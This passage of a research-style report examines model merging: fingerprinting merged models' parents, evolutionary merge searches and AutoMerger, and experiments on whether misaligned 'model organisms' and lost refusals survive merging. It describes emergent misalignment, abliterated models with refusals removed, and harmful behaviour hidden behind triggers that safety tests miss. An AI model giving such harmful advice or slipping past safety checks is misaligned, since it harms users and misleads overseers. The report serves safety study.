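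In the third test, the candidates for AlphaMonarch were Monarch-7B and two unrelated decoys. The tool gave Monarch a share of 1.000 and the decoys about zero, and correctly reported a single line of descent. Bin Adil and Aamir call Monarch the immediate ancestor, but NeuralMonarch-7B came between the two models. mlabonne's *AlphaMonarch-7B* describes AlphaMonarch as a DPO fine-tune of NeuralMonarch, and mlabonne's *NeuralMonarch-7B* describes NeuralMonarch as a DPO fine-tune of Monarch. The tool could not have identified NeuralMonarch because it wasn't among the candidates.

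The result became misleading when the list omitted Monarch and contained only earlier ancestors. The tool then divided the shares among those ancestors and gave one of them 0.44. It did not label AlphaMonarch as a merge, but a user who looked only at the shares could have mistaken them for a merge recipe.

The people who built the tool tested it on only three models, with short lists of candidates. The Monarch result is still impressive, because random deletion and closely related parents both make the problem harder.

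### Other fingerprints for merges

Several other methods can detect that a merge is related to its parents, but they don't estimate each parent's share. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares patterns in the models' attention layers, gave similarities of at least 0.95 between a merge and each of its three parents. *FNF* (2026) compared the internal activity of EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of the same three models, with that of its parents and also detected the relationship.

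High similarity doesn't identify a merged model's parents. In the *AttnDiff* comparison, even the plain cosine between the weights was about 0.999 for all three, which is expected if they share a base. A useful test would include fine-tunes of that base that were not parents, but the comparison for this merge had none.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a method that used specially designed prompts to recognize 64 of 70 merges as descendants of Llama-3-8B. The method could expose a false claim about the base model, but it does not identify which fine-tunes went into the merge.

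Thakur and Khoury come closer to measuring shares in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026). They mixed small networks with independently trained ones in different proportions, and their similarity score rose with the original network's share (rank correlation 0.96). As in the MoTHer experiment, the ingredients had no common ancestor, which made them easier to distinguish than two fine-tunes of Mistral 7B.

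### Searching for a misaligned ancestor

None of these methods can take an undocumented merge and produce the names of its parents. For modelDNA, this is partly a mathematical limit. Suppose that y is a merge of two models and that x₁ has the share α. Then for any choice of x₂, there is a set of weights that fits perfectly as the other parent:

x₁ = [y − (1−α)x₂]/α

*Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) addresses the related problem of recovering one parent from a merged model, but its formula for that parent also includes the other parents' weights. A misaligned ancestor can therefore be found only if someone already has its weights or fingerprint and thinks to check for it.

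One could instead include the whole Mistral 7B family, which Horwitz and colleagues counted at about 17,500 models. At two minutes each, one computer could fingerprint all of them in about 24 days, and the fingerprints would take up about 26 gigabytes. Interpreting the results would be harder. Many of these models are near-copies or close relatives, like two of Monarch's parents, so very different combinations could fit almost equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir haven't tested the method on nearly this many candidates.

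Distant ancestors are also hard to identify. Suppose a model organism went into a merge that later became a parent of the model under investigation. If that intermediate merge is on the list of candidates, it should receive the whole share and the organism almost none, so the investigator also has to analyze the merge's own parents. If it isn't on the list, the organism may receive some of the merge's share, but so may harmless relatives. Small shares are hard to detect too. Errors in the Monarch test were about 0.01 even with every parent listed, so in a similar case a share of one percent would be indistinguishable from zero.

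Deleted models are also harder to test for. In the disputes over contaminated merges, anyone who wanted to test for Marcoroni after it disappeared from the hub would have needed to find a surviving copy.

Weights also don't show whether a model was trained on another model's output (distillation). Thakur and Khoury trained small language models from scratch to imitate others. The imitators scored about 0.002 for shared ancestry, while the lowest score for a true descendant was 0.855. The imitators agreed with their teachers only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did, but a closer imitator trained from scratch would not inherit any weights either. If someone trained a clean base model on text written by a misaligned one, comparing weights would identify the clean base but probably not the misaligned teacher.

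Finally, people can deliberately disguise a model's origins, so the absence of a match does not prove that a model has no misaligned ancestor.

### Publishing fingerprints of model organisms

Researchers who release a model organism could publish its fingerprint with it. The model would then be on the list of candidate parents before anyone had a reason to suspect it, and the fingerprint would still be available if the model were deleted. Nobody can run a model from a 1.5-megabyte sample, so researchers could also publish fingerprints of organisms they considered too risky to release, in case the weights got out. People merging models could then check a promising parent before using it, and Hugging Face could check new uploads automatically.

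A community project called SHA-Index already collects hashes of the model files on the hub. A hash is a short code computed from a file's exact contents, so it can identify a copy uploaded under another name. But Thakur and Khoury point out that changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. A list of hashes would therefore not detect a merge. modelDNA's fingerprints would be more suitable, but its reference database would need to include more than base models.

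Publishing only the organism's fingerprint could lead to false accusations. Suppose researchers make an organism by briefly training a popular chat model on harmful examples, and someone else makes a harmless merge that is half that chat model. If the list contains the organism but not the chat model, the organism will receive most of the chat model's share. For example, if the harmful training changed the weights a third as much as the chat training had, and in a perpendicular direction, the organism's estimated share would be 0.5/(1 + 1/9) = 0.45. If the chat model were also on the list, the organism's estimated share would fall to about zero. Researchers should therefore publish the fingerprints of both the organism and the chat model.

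Very light training would remain a problem. Bin Adil and Aamir's scan misclassified one fine-tune of Llama 2 as a quantized copy because its weights had changed so little, and they warn that at four bits or fewer, rounding can change a model about as much as light fine-tuning does. An organism made with a small adapter might differ just as little from its starting model. A register would also include only the organisms researchers chose to report. Even if the register helped identify one in a popular merge, someone would still have to test whether the merge misbehaves.

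## Searching automatically for high-scoring merges

Most people who made leaderboard merges picked the parent models and settings by hand, submitted the result and waited for its score. Evolutionary merging automates this trial and error. A program makes hundreds of merges, scores each one, and uses the best to choose the next merges to try. It selects only by score, so whether it keeps a misaligned parent depends on how that parent affects the score.

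### How the search works

The user first chooses a pool of parents, a merging method and a set of test questions. The program then treats each recipe as a short list of numbers. For three parents merged with DARE and TIES, six numbers are enough, a mixing weight and a density (the fraction of changes to keep) for each parent. The search runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of recipes at random.
2. Make the merges and score them on the test questions.
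3. Keep the recipes with the best scores.
4. Create new recipes by combining the best ones or changing them slightly.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then output the best recipe found.

Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced this method for language models in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). They used the CMA-ES algorithm, which draws recipes from a bell-shaped distribution. After each round, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the best recipes and adjusts the spread.

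"Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes" describes merging one Japanese model with two English mathematics models, all fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, to make a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. The researchers scored each merge on 1,069 GSM8K test questions translated into Japanese. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. With six numbers to set, the search algorithm CMA-ES tried nine recipes per round, so the 1,000 trials took about 111 rounds. The final test used the other 250 questions in the GSM8K test set.

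Akiba and colleagues couldn't get accurate scores from GSM8K's official training questions, the obvious choice, because the mathematics models had already trained on them.

| Model | Size | Mathematics in Japanese | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese parent) | 7B | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (mathematics parent) | 7B | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (mathematics parent) | 7B | 30.0 | 56.5 |
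| TIES merge, no search | 7B | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE and TIES merge, no search | 7B | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Searched mixing weights and densities | 7B | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Searched layer order | 10B | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches | 10B | 55.2 | 66.2 |

With the same parents and merging method, the search raised the mathematics score from 35.2 to 52.0, or 42 more correct answers out of 250, slightly above GPT-3.5's 50.4. The best recipe gave the three parents similar mixing weights that added up to nearly 2, whereas the weights in an ordinary average add up to 1. Fine-tuning the parents on the same 1,069 questions raised the score to 43.2 at most and often damaged their general Japanese ability.

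The search over layer order keeps the parents' weights fixed and changes which layers process the text and in what order. Two 32-layer models have 64 layers in total, so if each of 60 steps can use any layer or none, there are 65^60 possible paths, or about 10^109. Akiba and colleagues reduced the number of options by listing all the layers in order three times and letting the search include or skip each of the 192 entries. The search also set factors that rescale the signal when it jumps between layers.

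This kind of merge can in principle join models that don't share a base, so a model organism could enter merges outside its own family. However, Akiba and colleagues used fine-tunes of one base, and they report that the simple rescaling fails if one model has had much more fine-tuning than the other.

They acknowledge that their merges inherited the parents' limitations and sometimes gave incoherent answers. They did not study alignment.

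### Cheaper versions of the search

Arcee AI added an evolutionary mode to mergekit in April 2024. Goddard (2024), in *Evolutionary Model Merging with MergeKit*, writes that one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough for 7B models. By default, the program stops after roughly 100 merges and saves the best recipe as an ordinary mergekit file. According to the mode's documentation, Arcee AI's *mergekit-evolve*, some of the listed models may not end up in the final merge.

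Users choose what the score measures. Goddard declined to optimize for the Open LLM Leaderboard, saying he was not "an evil little gnome", and used two custom tests instead. One tested spatial reasoning, and the other checked whether the model ended its answer properly in a common chat format, because merges often fail to follow any one format. A model that kept writing INST after its answers would probably have lost points on the second test.

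Scoring takes up most of the computing time. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, reduced the cost by giving each merge only 20 to 100 questions and predicting its answers to the rest. They used item response theory, a statistical method from exam design. With γ for a model's abilities, α for the abilities a question requires and β for its difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / [1 + exp(−α·γ + β)]

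They estimated α and β from public Open LLM Leaderboard results and each parent's γ from its answers to the full set of questions. They assumed that a merge's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities, so they only had to estimate the weights for each new merge, which takes few questions.

| Search | Merges tried | Questions per merge | Estimated time on one RTX 4090 | Accuracy on Japanese GSM8K |
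|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 0.49 |
| Mencattini and colleagues | 175 | 100 | 21 hours | 0.42 |
| Mencattini and colleagues | 175 | 50 | 12 hours 20 minutes | 0.38 |
| Mencattini and colleagues | 175 | 20 | 10 hours 15 minutes | 0.34 |

The RTX 4090 is a consumer graphics card. Part of the saving comes from trying fewer merges, and accuracy fell with fewer questions. To check that the gains didn't come from adapting to the question format, Mencattini and colleagues ran the same search on an Italian model merged with itself, and its score went down.

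Other methods reduce the number of merges or choose the parents differently. Song and Zheng report that Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to predict which settings are worth trying, can match evolutionary search with far fewer merges when only the mixing weights vary. *Improving Model Merging with Natural Niches* describes a search that keeps a varied population of models and picks promising pairs to merge. The method in *EvoGM* (2026) learns which mixing weights tend to work and reuses its best merges as parents in later rounds.

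There seems to be no documented case of an evolved merge from 2025 or 2026 ranking highly on a public leaderboard. Mencattini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such models were absent from these rankings, probably because the search needed too much computing power for hobbyists with one GPU. *Model Merging*, a 2026 thesis by Crisostomi, one of those colleagues, repeats the observation. Some evolved merges may have gone unnoticed, since a maker can run the search privately and publish a recipe that looks like any other. Merges made after the main leaderboard closed also had no comparable ranking to enter.

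### AutoMerger

A simpler program did reach the top. Maxime Labonne's AutoMerger picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them. According to kosti's *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, it used slerp with a probability of 40 percent and DARE with TIES otherwise. AutoMerger didn't optimize its recipes, but the process still selected for high scores, because a merge that scored well enough entered the top 20 and could become a parent.

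By April 2024, the slerp merge YamshadowExperiment28-7B had already been first in its size class for a week, according to Labonne's post *AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard*. One of its parents, YamShadow-7B, was also an AutoMerger merge. The other was yam-peleg's Experiment28-7B, from the same series as Experiment26, the model with the INST fault.

YamshadowExperiment28 also sometimes breaks and writes "INST" many times, according to its model card, *YamshadowExperiment28-7B* (2024), which says its leaderboard results are probably due to overfitting. On another ranking, YALL, it came only ninth among AutoMerger's merges, although their scores were close. Akiba and colleagues had predicted that AutoMerger would produce merges overfitted to the leaderboard's tests. They also noted that Labonne aimed more to collect data on merging than to make better models.

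Experiment28 also went into other AutoMerger merges. The recipe in Labonne's *Experiment28Yam-7B* combines Experiment28 with yam-jom-7B-slerp, which was itself a merge, judging by its name.

AutoMerger's output is hard to count because some of its repositories contain no model. Automerger's *MergerixYamshadowexperiment28-7B* repository has a model card but no weights, and a user opened a thread titled "autogenerated merges are all empty" on the page for mlabonne's *AutoMerger*. A survey that counts repositories would include these empty ones as merges.

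### How often ordinary merges improve on their parents

Search and leaderboards select the best merges, so their results give a misleading impression of merges in general. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, instead merged randomly chosen public fine-tunes. They collected twelve fine-tunes of each of four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. For each base they drew 15 random groups of two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes, and also merged all twelve. They tried six merging methods and scored the merges on 16 benchmarks.

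The table gives the share of merges that beat their base model, followed by the mean change in percentage points, averaged over the four bases.

| Method | 2 parents | 4 parents | 12 parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49%, −0.02 | 88%, +0.50 | 100%, +1.02 |
| TIES | 78%, +0.11 | 85%, +0.14 | 75%, +0.13 |
| Model Stock | 53%, +0.02 | 77%, +0.06 | 100%, +0.13 |
| Subspace Boosting with task arithmetic | 23%, −4.52 | 58%, −2.55 | 100%, +1.07 |
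| TSV-Merge | 22%, −1.41 | 22%, −1.75 | 0%, −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33%, −0.47 | 30%, −1.23 | 0%, −5.36 |

The last column covers only one merge per base. Model Stock moves the merge back towards the base when the parents' changes to the base differ. The last three methods in the table adjust the main directions in which the parents changed each layer.

The individual fine-tunes scored 1.11 points lower than their base on average, and only a quarter of them beat it. Merging many of them with task arithmetic was better than picking one at random, though the gain over the base was only about a point. Hitit and colleagues divided the combined changes by the number of parents, so their version of task arithmetic is an equal average. The parents' task vectors were nearly perpendicular, and the average of twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 1/√12, or 0.29, times as long as each one.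 The merges therefore stayed close to the base, which helps explain why the gains were small and reliable.

It is less clear how often merges beat their best parent. Hitit and colleagues compared the task arithmetic merges with the best fine-tune of each base, whether or not it was in the merge. They report that 52 percent of two-parent merges beat it, by 0.08 points on average, and 75 percent of twelve-parent merges did, by 1.13 points. But in the same comparison, nine of the twelve individual Qwen3 4B fine-tunes beat the supposed best one, which is impossible if it was the best.

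The other results still limit how large the gain could be. For three of the bases, the twelve-parent merge beat the base by 0.74 to 0.89 points. Some individual fine-tunes also beat the base, so the merge's lead over its best parent, if any, must have been smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B, the merge scored at least 0.58 points below its best parent.

Five of the study's 48 fine-tunes had "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone had edited them to remove the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Every base model had at least one of these fine-tunes, so every twelve-parent merge included at least one. None of the 16 benchmarks tested refusals, so it is unknown whether these merges still refused harmful requests. Hitit and colleagues warn that merging models of unknown origin can amplify undesirable behaviour.

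### An example of selection

Suppose a program merges a harmless model with model X, which is good at mathematics but gives harmful advice in reply to 30 percent of requests for advice. With w for X's share of the merge, let the benchmark score be:

S(w) = 70 + 8w − 10w²

The term 8w is the benefit of X's mathematical skill, and −10w² is the damage from combining two different models. Suppose also that the merge gives harmful advice 30w percent of the time.

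The program first tries shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which score 71.2, 71.5 and 70.0. It drops 0.8 and tries new values near the other two. Shares of 0.35 and 0.45 both score about 71.58, and 0.40, halfway between them, scores 71.60. No other share does better, so the program chooses 0.40. The resulting merge gives harmful advice 12 percent of the time. It inherited this tendency along with the mathematical skill, although nothing in the search favoured harmful advice.

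If X's harmful training had also damaged its general abilities, its contribution to the score might have been a loss of 2w instead of a gain of 8w. The score would then be highest at w = 0, which leaves X out of the merge.

A model organism could improve a merge's score entirely because of the model its makers started with. If researchers briefly train a strong chat model on harmful examples, the organism may keep most of that model's skill and be selected for the recipe because of it. If the original chat model is also in the pool, the organism has little advantage over it.

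Real searches remove unhelpful parents less cleanly than this example suggests. Akiba and colleagues added up to eight irrelevant models to their pool, including French, Arabic and biomedical ones. Giving these models a weight of zero would have kept the original result, but the mathematics score fell from 50.0 to 46.8 with one irrelevant model and to 40.8 with eight. With eleven parents and two numbers per parent, the search had 22 numbers to set, and 1,000 trials were apparently too few to find the best recipe. A harmful parent that lowers the score by a few points could therefore also remain in the recipe.

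### Adding a safety test to the score

Mergekit lets users add their own tests and give each one a weight, including a negative weight for results that should be low. A user could therefore subtract points for harmful answers. Neither Akiba and colleagues nor Arcee AI describe a search that did this, but the example can be extended to show what to expect. If each percentage point of harmful advice costs c points, the total becomes:

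70 + (8 − 30c)w − 10w²

The best share is then w = (8 − 30c)/20, or zero once c reaches about 0.27.

| Penalty c | Share of X | Harmful advice | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12% | 71.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 7.5% | 71.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 3% | 70.7 |
| 0.27 or more | 0 | 0% | 70.0 |

A small penalty reduces X's share without removing it. The exact numbers depend on the assumption that harmful behaviour is proportional to X's share, which may be wrong. If X gives harmful advice only after a trigger that the safety test doesn't include, the test detects no harmful advice and X keeps its share of 0.40, however large the penalty.

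The search can also treat safety and performance as separate goals. Mencattini and colleagues treated four languages this way, looking for merges that could not be improved in one language without getting worse in another. Their merged model improved in all four. In the example, however, a larger share of X raises the benchmark score but also increases harm, so every share from 0 to 0.40 meets this standard. The program would return the whole range, and the user would still have to decide how much harm to accept.

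Any test used in the search can also be overfitted, because choosing the highest of many scores tends to favour lucky merges. Suppose 175 merges could each answer 40 percent of all possible questions correctly, and their scores differed only by independent chance. The best would be expected to score about 70 percent on a test of 20 questions and about 44 percent on a test of 1,069. Real merges share parents and questions, so their errors are not independent, and the method of Mencattini and colleagues is designed to reduce the error from small samples, but the selection still tends to favour lucky merges.

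The same applies to safety tests. If each of the 175 merges independently gave harmful answers to 5 percent of prompts, each would have a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of giving no harmful answers on a 20-prompt test, so about 63 would pass. With 100 prompts, about one would pass. Akiba and colleagues kept 250 mathematics questions out of their search to get a fair final score. A developer who adds a safety test would similarly need a separate set of safety prompts for the finished merge.

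## Experiments on whether misalignment survives merging

A misaligned parent endangers a merged model only if its misalignment survives merging. In the most direct experiment so far, merging a model organism in equal parts with a harmless adapter removed almost all of its broad misalignment, but more than 90 percent remained when the other adapter was also misaligned. In older experiments, one unsafe parent could make a merge much less safe, but those experiments measured whether the merge still refused harmful requests, not whether it was broadly misaligned.

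### Merges with one unsafe parent

In the earliest study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged general chat models, which usually refuse harmful requests, with specialist models that often comply. They gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to measure the percentage of safe replies.

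The table shows this percentage for merges made with a combination of DARE and TIES. For the grid search, Hammoud and colleagues tried many fixed settings and kept the merge that did best on questions about subjects such as biology. The other two columns are for evolutionary searches.

| Parents | Parents' safe replies | Grid search | Evolutionary search, subject questions only | Evolutionary search, safety questions added |
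|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, MAmmoTH2 | 91.5, 64.8 | 72.9 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, OpenBioLLM | 97.9, 48.3 | 89.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, WizardMath, MAmmoTH2 | 91.6, 80.0, 65.0 | 72.8 | 48.3 | 81.1 |

Every merge was less safe than its safest parent, but the gap varied widely. With grid search, the Mistral merge scored about five points below its parents' average safety, and the Llama merge about 16 points above. The Llama merge was much closer to its safe parent than to its unsafe one, so "spoils the bunch" is too strong a description of that result.

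Two of the merges from the search on subject questions were less safe than any of their parents. One possible reason is that Hammoud and colleagues used the chat model as the base when calculating the task vectors. In task arithmetic, and approximately in TIES, the base's share of the merge is 1 minus the sum of the other parents' mixing weights. If two specialists have mixing weights of 0.8 each, the chat model's share is −0.6, so the merge moves away from the only parent that reliably refuses. A search can choose mixing weights that add up to well over 1, as the one by Akiba and colleagues did.

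Hammoud and colleagues found a similar result in mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, a merge that had over 3,000 downloads by June 2024. Its seven parents included Marcoroni-7B-v3, the suspected source of contamination in many leaderboard merges, and an earlier version of go-bruins. The parents gave safe replies to between 61.8 and 93.0 percent of the prompts, while the merge did so for only 53.0 percent. The merge wasn't consistently better than its parents in other respects.

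A single defective parent can also damage a merge's abilities. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), merging four adapters lowered the GSM8K score of Llama 3.1 8B by 10.5 percentage points when all four were sound and by 21.7 points when one was defective.

### Adding safety questions to the search

As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues treated refusal as another skill to optimize when merging. They had an uncensored model write harmful questions, collected the parents' answers and used Llama Guard 2 to pick out the refusals. They also had the specialists write and answer questions in their own subjects. They then searched for mixing weights that made the merged model likely to give both the refusals and the subject answers.

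For the Llama pair, this raised the share of safe replies from 80.1 to 96.1 percent, while accuracy on biology questions stayed at 73.8 percent. The search took about 45 minutes on four data-centre GPUs. The merged Mistral model also improved, but remained 13 points below its safe parent. The method needs at least one parent that refuses reliably, because the refusals come from the parents.

The choice of test questions affected the merged model's safety even when no safety questions were included. In a TIES merge of the Llama pair, replacing the generated biology questions with real exam questions raised safe replies from 79.8 to 89.7 percent. The exam questions didn't test refusal, so the increase was a side effect of the search arriving at different weights. The safety of a merge selected only for its subject scores may therefore depend a good deal on chance.

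None of these parents was a model organism. MAmmoTH2, a science and mathematics model, often fails to refuse harmful requests, but there is no reason to expect it to answer ordinary questions with malicious advice. Later work tested models that do give such advice.

### Merging real model organisms

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) used four model organisms published by other researchers. Each was an adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. All four also showed emergent misalignment, giving bad answers to questions unrelated to their training.

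They merged each organism with a partner adapter by linear averaging. Here λ stands for the partner's mixing weight.

Before merging, Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the partner's changes to match the size of the organism's in each part of the network. Otherwise, different partners could contribute very different amounts to the merged model at the same mixing weight of 0.5.

The experiments tested for broad misalignment with eight general questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and for narrow misalignment with versions of the same questions set in medicine or finance. A judge model rated the answers. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent, which excluded gibberish from broken merges. One person rated 62 of the answers and agreed with the judge on 90 percent of them.

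The table shows how much broad misalignment remained. The partner was either a harmless adapter or the other organism for the same model.

| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmless adapter | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen, second organism | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Llama, harmless adapter | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
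| Llama, second organism | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

The percentages are relative to the organism's own rate of misaligned answers when its merge partner is harmless, and to the weighted average of both organisms' rates when the partner is a second organism.

These percentages also don't measure how often the original organisms misbehave. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that similar medical fine-tunes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers about 21 to 28 percent of the time. If an organism gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, 95 percent retention would mean 19 misaligned answers in 100, and 1 percent retention would mean one in 500. Zhou and Rodolà scored about 1,400 coherent answers per setting in the tests with harmless partners, so at that rate the 1 percent figure would be based on about three misaligned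 answers.

The rows for a harmless partner cover only the medical organisms. When a random adapter made up a quarter of the merge, the financial organisms kept 87 percent of their broad misalignment on Qwen and 60 percent on Llama, compared with 38 and 36 percent for the medical organisms. The share of the merge at which misalignment disappears therefore depends on the organism, even within one base model.

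### Why half the weight doesn't give half the misalignment

The earlier example of an automated search assumed that harmful behaviour is proportional to model X's share of the merge, which was 40 percent in the chosen merge. If X instead behaved like the Qwen medical organism and had a harmless partner of matched size, that merge would give almost no harmful advice.

A likely reason is that broad misalignment requires a fairly large change to the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared how Qwen2.5-14B responds when told that it is reckless and when told that it is cautious. The study extracted a pattern of internal activity from the difference and added it to the unmodified model at five increasing strengths. The model then gave misaligned answers 0.0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent of the time. If an organism's training acts in a similar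 way, halving its weight changes could remove nearly all of its misaligned answers.

This would also explain why a second organism makes such a difference. Nadaf examined three published organisms for the same Qwen model, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. All three shifted the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. If two shifts have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, averaging them equally keeps (1 + 0.9)/2, or 95 percent, of each shift along its original direction, compared with half if they are perpendicular.

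Another of Nadaf's results complicates this explanation. Three of four harmful adapters each raised the probability of misaligned answers more on their own than all four did when added together at full strength. But training on a mixture of harmless data raised it almost as much as the four combined adapters did, so this probability isn't a good measure of misalignment by itself.

Zhou and Rodolà also tested whether merging can create an ability that both parents mostly lack. They used adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activity. An adapter trained on two tasks together uncovered a hidden word 23.7 percent of the time. Adapters trained on only one of the tasks did so at most 9.5 percent of the time, and merges of those adapters at most 12.6 percent. This makes it less likely that a merge of harmless models would develop emergent misalignment on its own, though one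 ability in one family of adapters is limited evidence. A merge can still lose its parents' refusal behavior, because that requires no new ability.

### Narrow harm lasts longer than broad harm

The organisms' narrow misalignment survived dilution better than their broad misalignment. When a harmless adapter made up 40 percent of the merge, the Qwen medical organism kept 37 percent of its misalignment on medical questions but only 10 percent on general ones. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two kinds in four organisms at seven mixing weights. Narrow misalignment survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and broad misalignment in none. On Llama, the pattern was the same when a mathematics adapter or a retrieval adapter replaced the first harmless adapter.

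A developer could therefore ask a merge some general questions, find nothing wrong and release a model that still gives dangerous medical advice. Testing for this is easy if the developer knows the subject of the organism's training data, but if nobody knows the merge contains an organism, the developer has to guess which subjects to test.

The difference exists only if some of the organism's behaviour survives merging. In a comparison of merging methods, both kinds of misalignment had practically disappeared when the models were mixed in equal parts.

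| Method, with the partner at 20% | Qwen: broad / narrow | Llama: broad / narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55% / 70% | 44% / 69% |
| DARE | 56% / 76% | 43% / 69% |
| Magnitude pruning | 40% / 70% | 37% / 61% |
| DARE with TIES | 39% / 59% | 33% / 49% |
| TIES | 26% / 50% | 14% / 36% |

TIES removed the most misalignment, even though its makers designed it to preserve what each parent had learned. Trimming small weight changes is probably not the main reason. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of the Qwen medical organism's changes, without merging it with another model, 74 percent of its broad misalignment remained. The step that picks one sign for each weight may remove more.

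Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. At λ = 0.1, linear merging on Llama left 63 percent of broad misalignment in this comparison but 77 percent in the main experiment, which scored about three times as many answers.

### Merges that restore refusal

Other researchers have used merging to make models safer. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) repaired this by merging the fine-tuned model with the original chat model. Their clearest case was Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on doctor-patient conversations. The table gives its harmful replies on two sets of harmful prompts and its score for medical answers.

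| Model | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | Medical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.00% | 1.22% | 0.524 |
| Medical fine-tune | 30.06% | 38.85% | 0.571 |
| Linear merge of the two | 0.32% | 4.06% | 0.574 |
| DARE merge | 5.61% | 23.41% | 0.576 |
| Slerp merge | 5.76% | 24.26% | 0.579 |

Linear merging looks much safer than slerp in the table, probably because the slerp merge contained more of the fine-tune. Farn and colleagues chose the mixing weight separately for each method, according to its medical performance, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the methods. At the same mixing weight, the two should be almost identical for models this similar.

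In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) changed only the layers that fine-tuning seemed to have made unsafe. For each layer, they took the difference between the chat model and its base model as the direction of safety training. If the fine-tune's changes didn't match that direction closely enough, they merged the layer with one from a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K had raised its share of harmful replies from 11.3 to 28.3 percent. The selective merge lowered it to 8.8 percent, and the mathematics score stayed at about 78. They found linear merging the most reliable, while TIES worked only in some cases.

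The same approach also works for specialist models. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3 models for medicine and finance substantially safer by merging in the weight changes from safety training, with little or no loss in their specialist scores.

Merging in a model without safety training has the opposite effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) merged chat models with the base models they came from and found that toxicity increased as the base model's share grew. No merge was less safe than the base model.

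### Why the results differ

Most of these results fit together if merging weakens behaviour that only one parent has learned. In Hammoud and colleagues' merges, the chat model had learned to refuse harmful requests, the specialist had learned little of this, and the merge refused less often than the chat model. A model organism has learned to give harmful answers, so merging it with a harmless model can weaken or remove that behaviour. Similarly, Farn and colleagues' fine-tune started from a chat model that refused, and merging it with that model reversed part of the damage.

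The size of the parents' changes matters too. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Gemma 3 1B on two separate tasks and merged the two resulting models in equal proportions. One model refused 88.0 percent of attempts to trick it into harmful answers. The other rated the harmfulness of medical prompts with 77.0 percent accuracy. The linear merge still refused 81.1 percent of the attacks, but its rating accuracy fell to 12.7 percent.

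The refusal training had used about 29 times as many examples as the rating fine-tune and changed each layer four to five times as much. When Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal amounts of data, refusal dropped from 77.0 percent in the parent to 58.8 percent in the linear merge, a much larger loss than before. But rating accuracy didn't recover, so the imbalance between the two fine-tunes wasn't the only cause. Rating harm may need more than half of its original weight changes to work, as broad misalignment seems to.

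Zhou and Rodolà matched the sizes of the parents' weight changes in their main experiment, but ordinary merges don't. Without matching, a heavily trained organism could dominate a lightly trained partner, and its misalignment might survive an equal merge. An organism with small weight changes could lose its misalignment much sooner. Zhou and Rodolà also ran some merges without matching sizes, and a retrieval adapter that made up only 10 percent of the merge removed both the broad and the narrow misalignment. They attribute this to the adapter's strong alignment, but larger weight changes in the adapter would have a similar effect.

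They also list as a limitation that they merged only adapters, whereas most leaderboard merges combined whole models. For linear averaging, the formula is the same once the organism's adapter is merged into its base model. However, a partner with changes to all of its weights also alters parts of the network that an adapter leaves alone, such as the layer that turns internal activity into words. The adapter experiments don't show how much this matters.

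### When both parents share a misaligned ancestor

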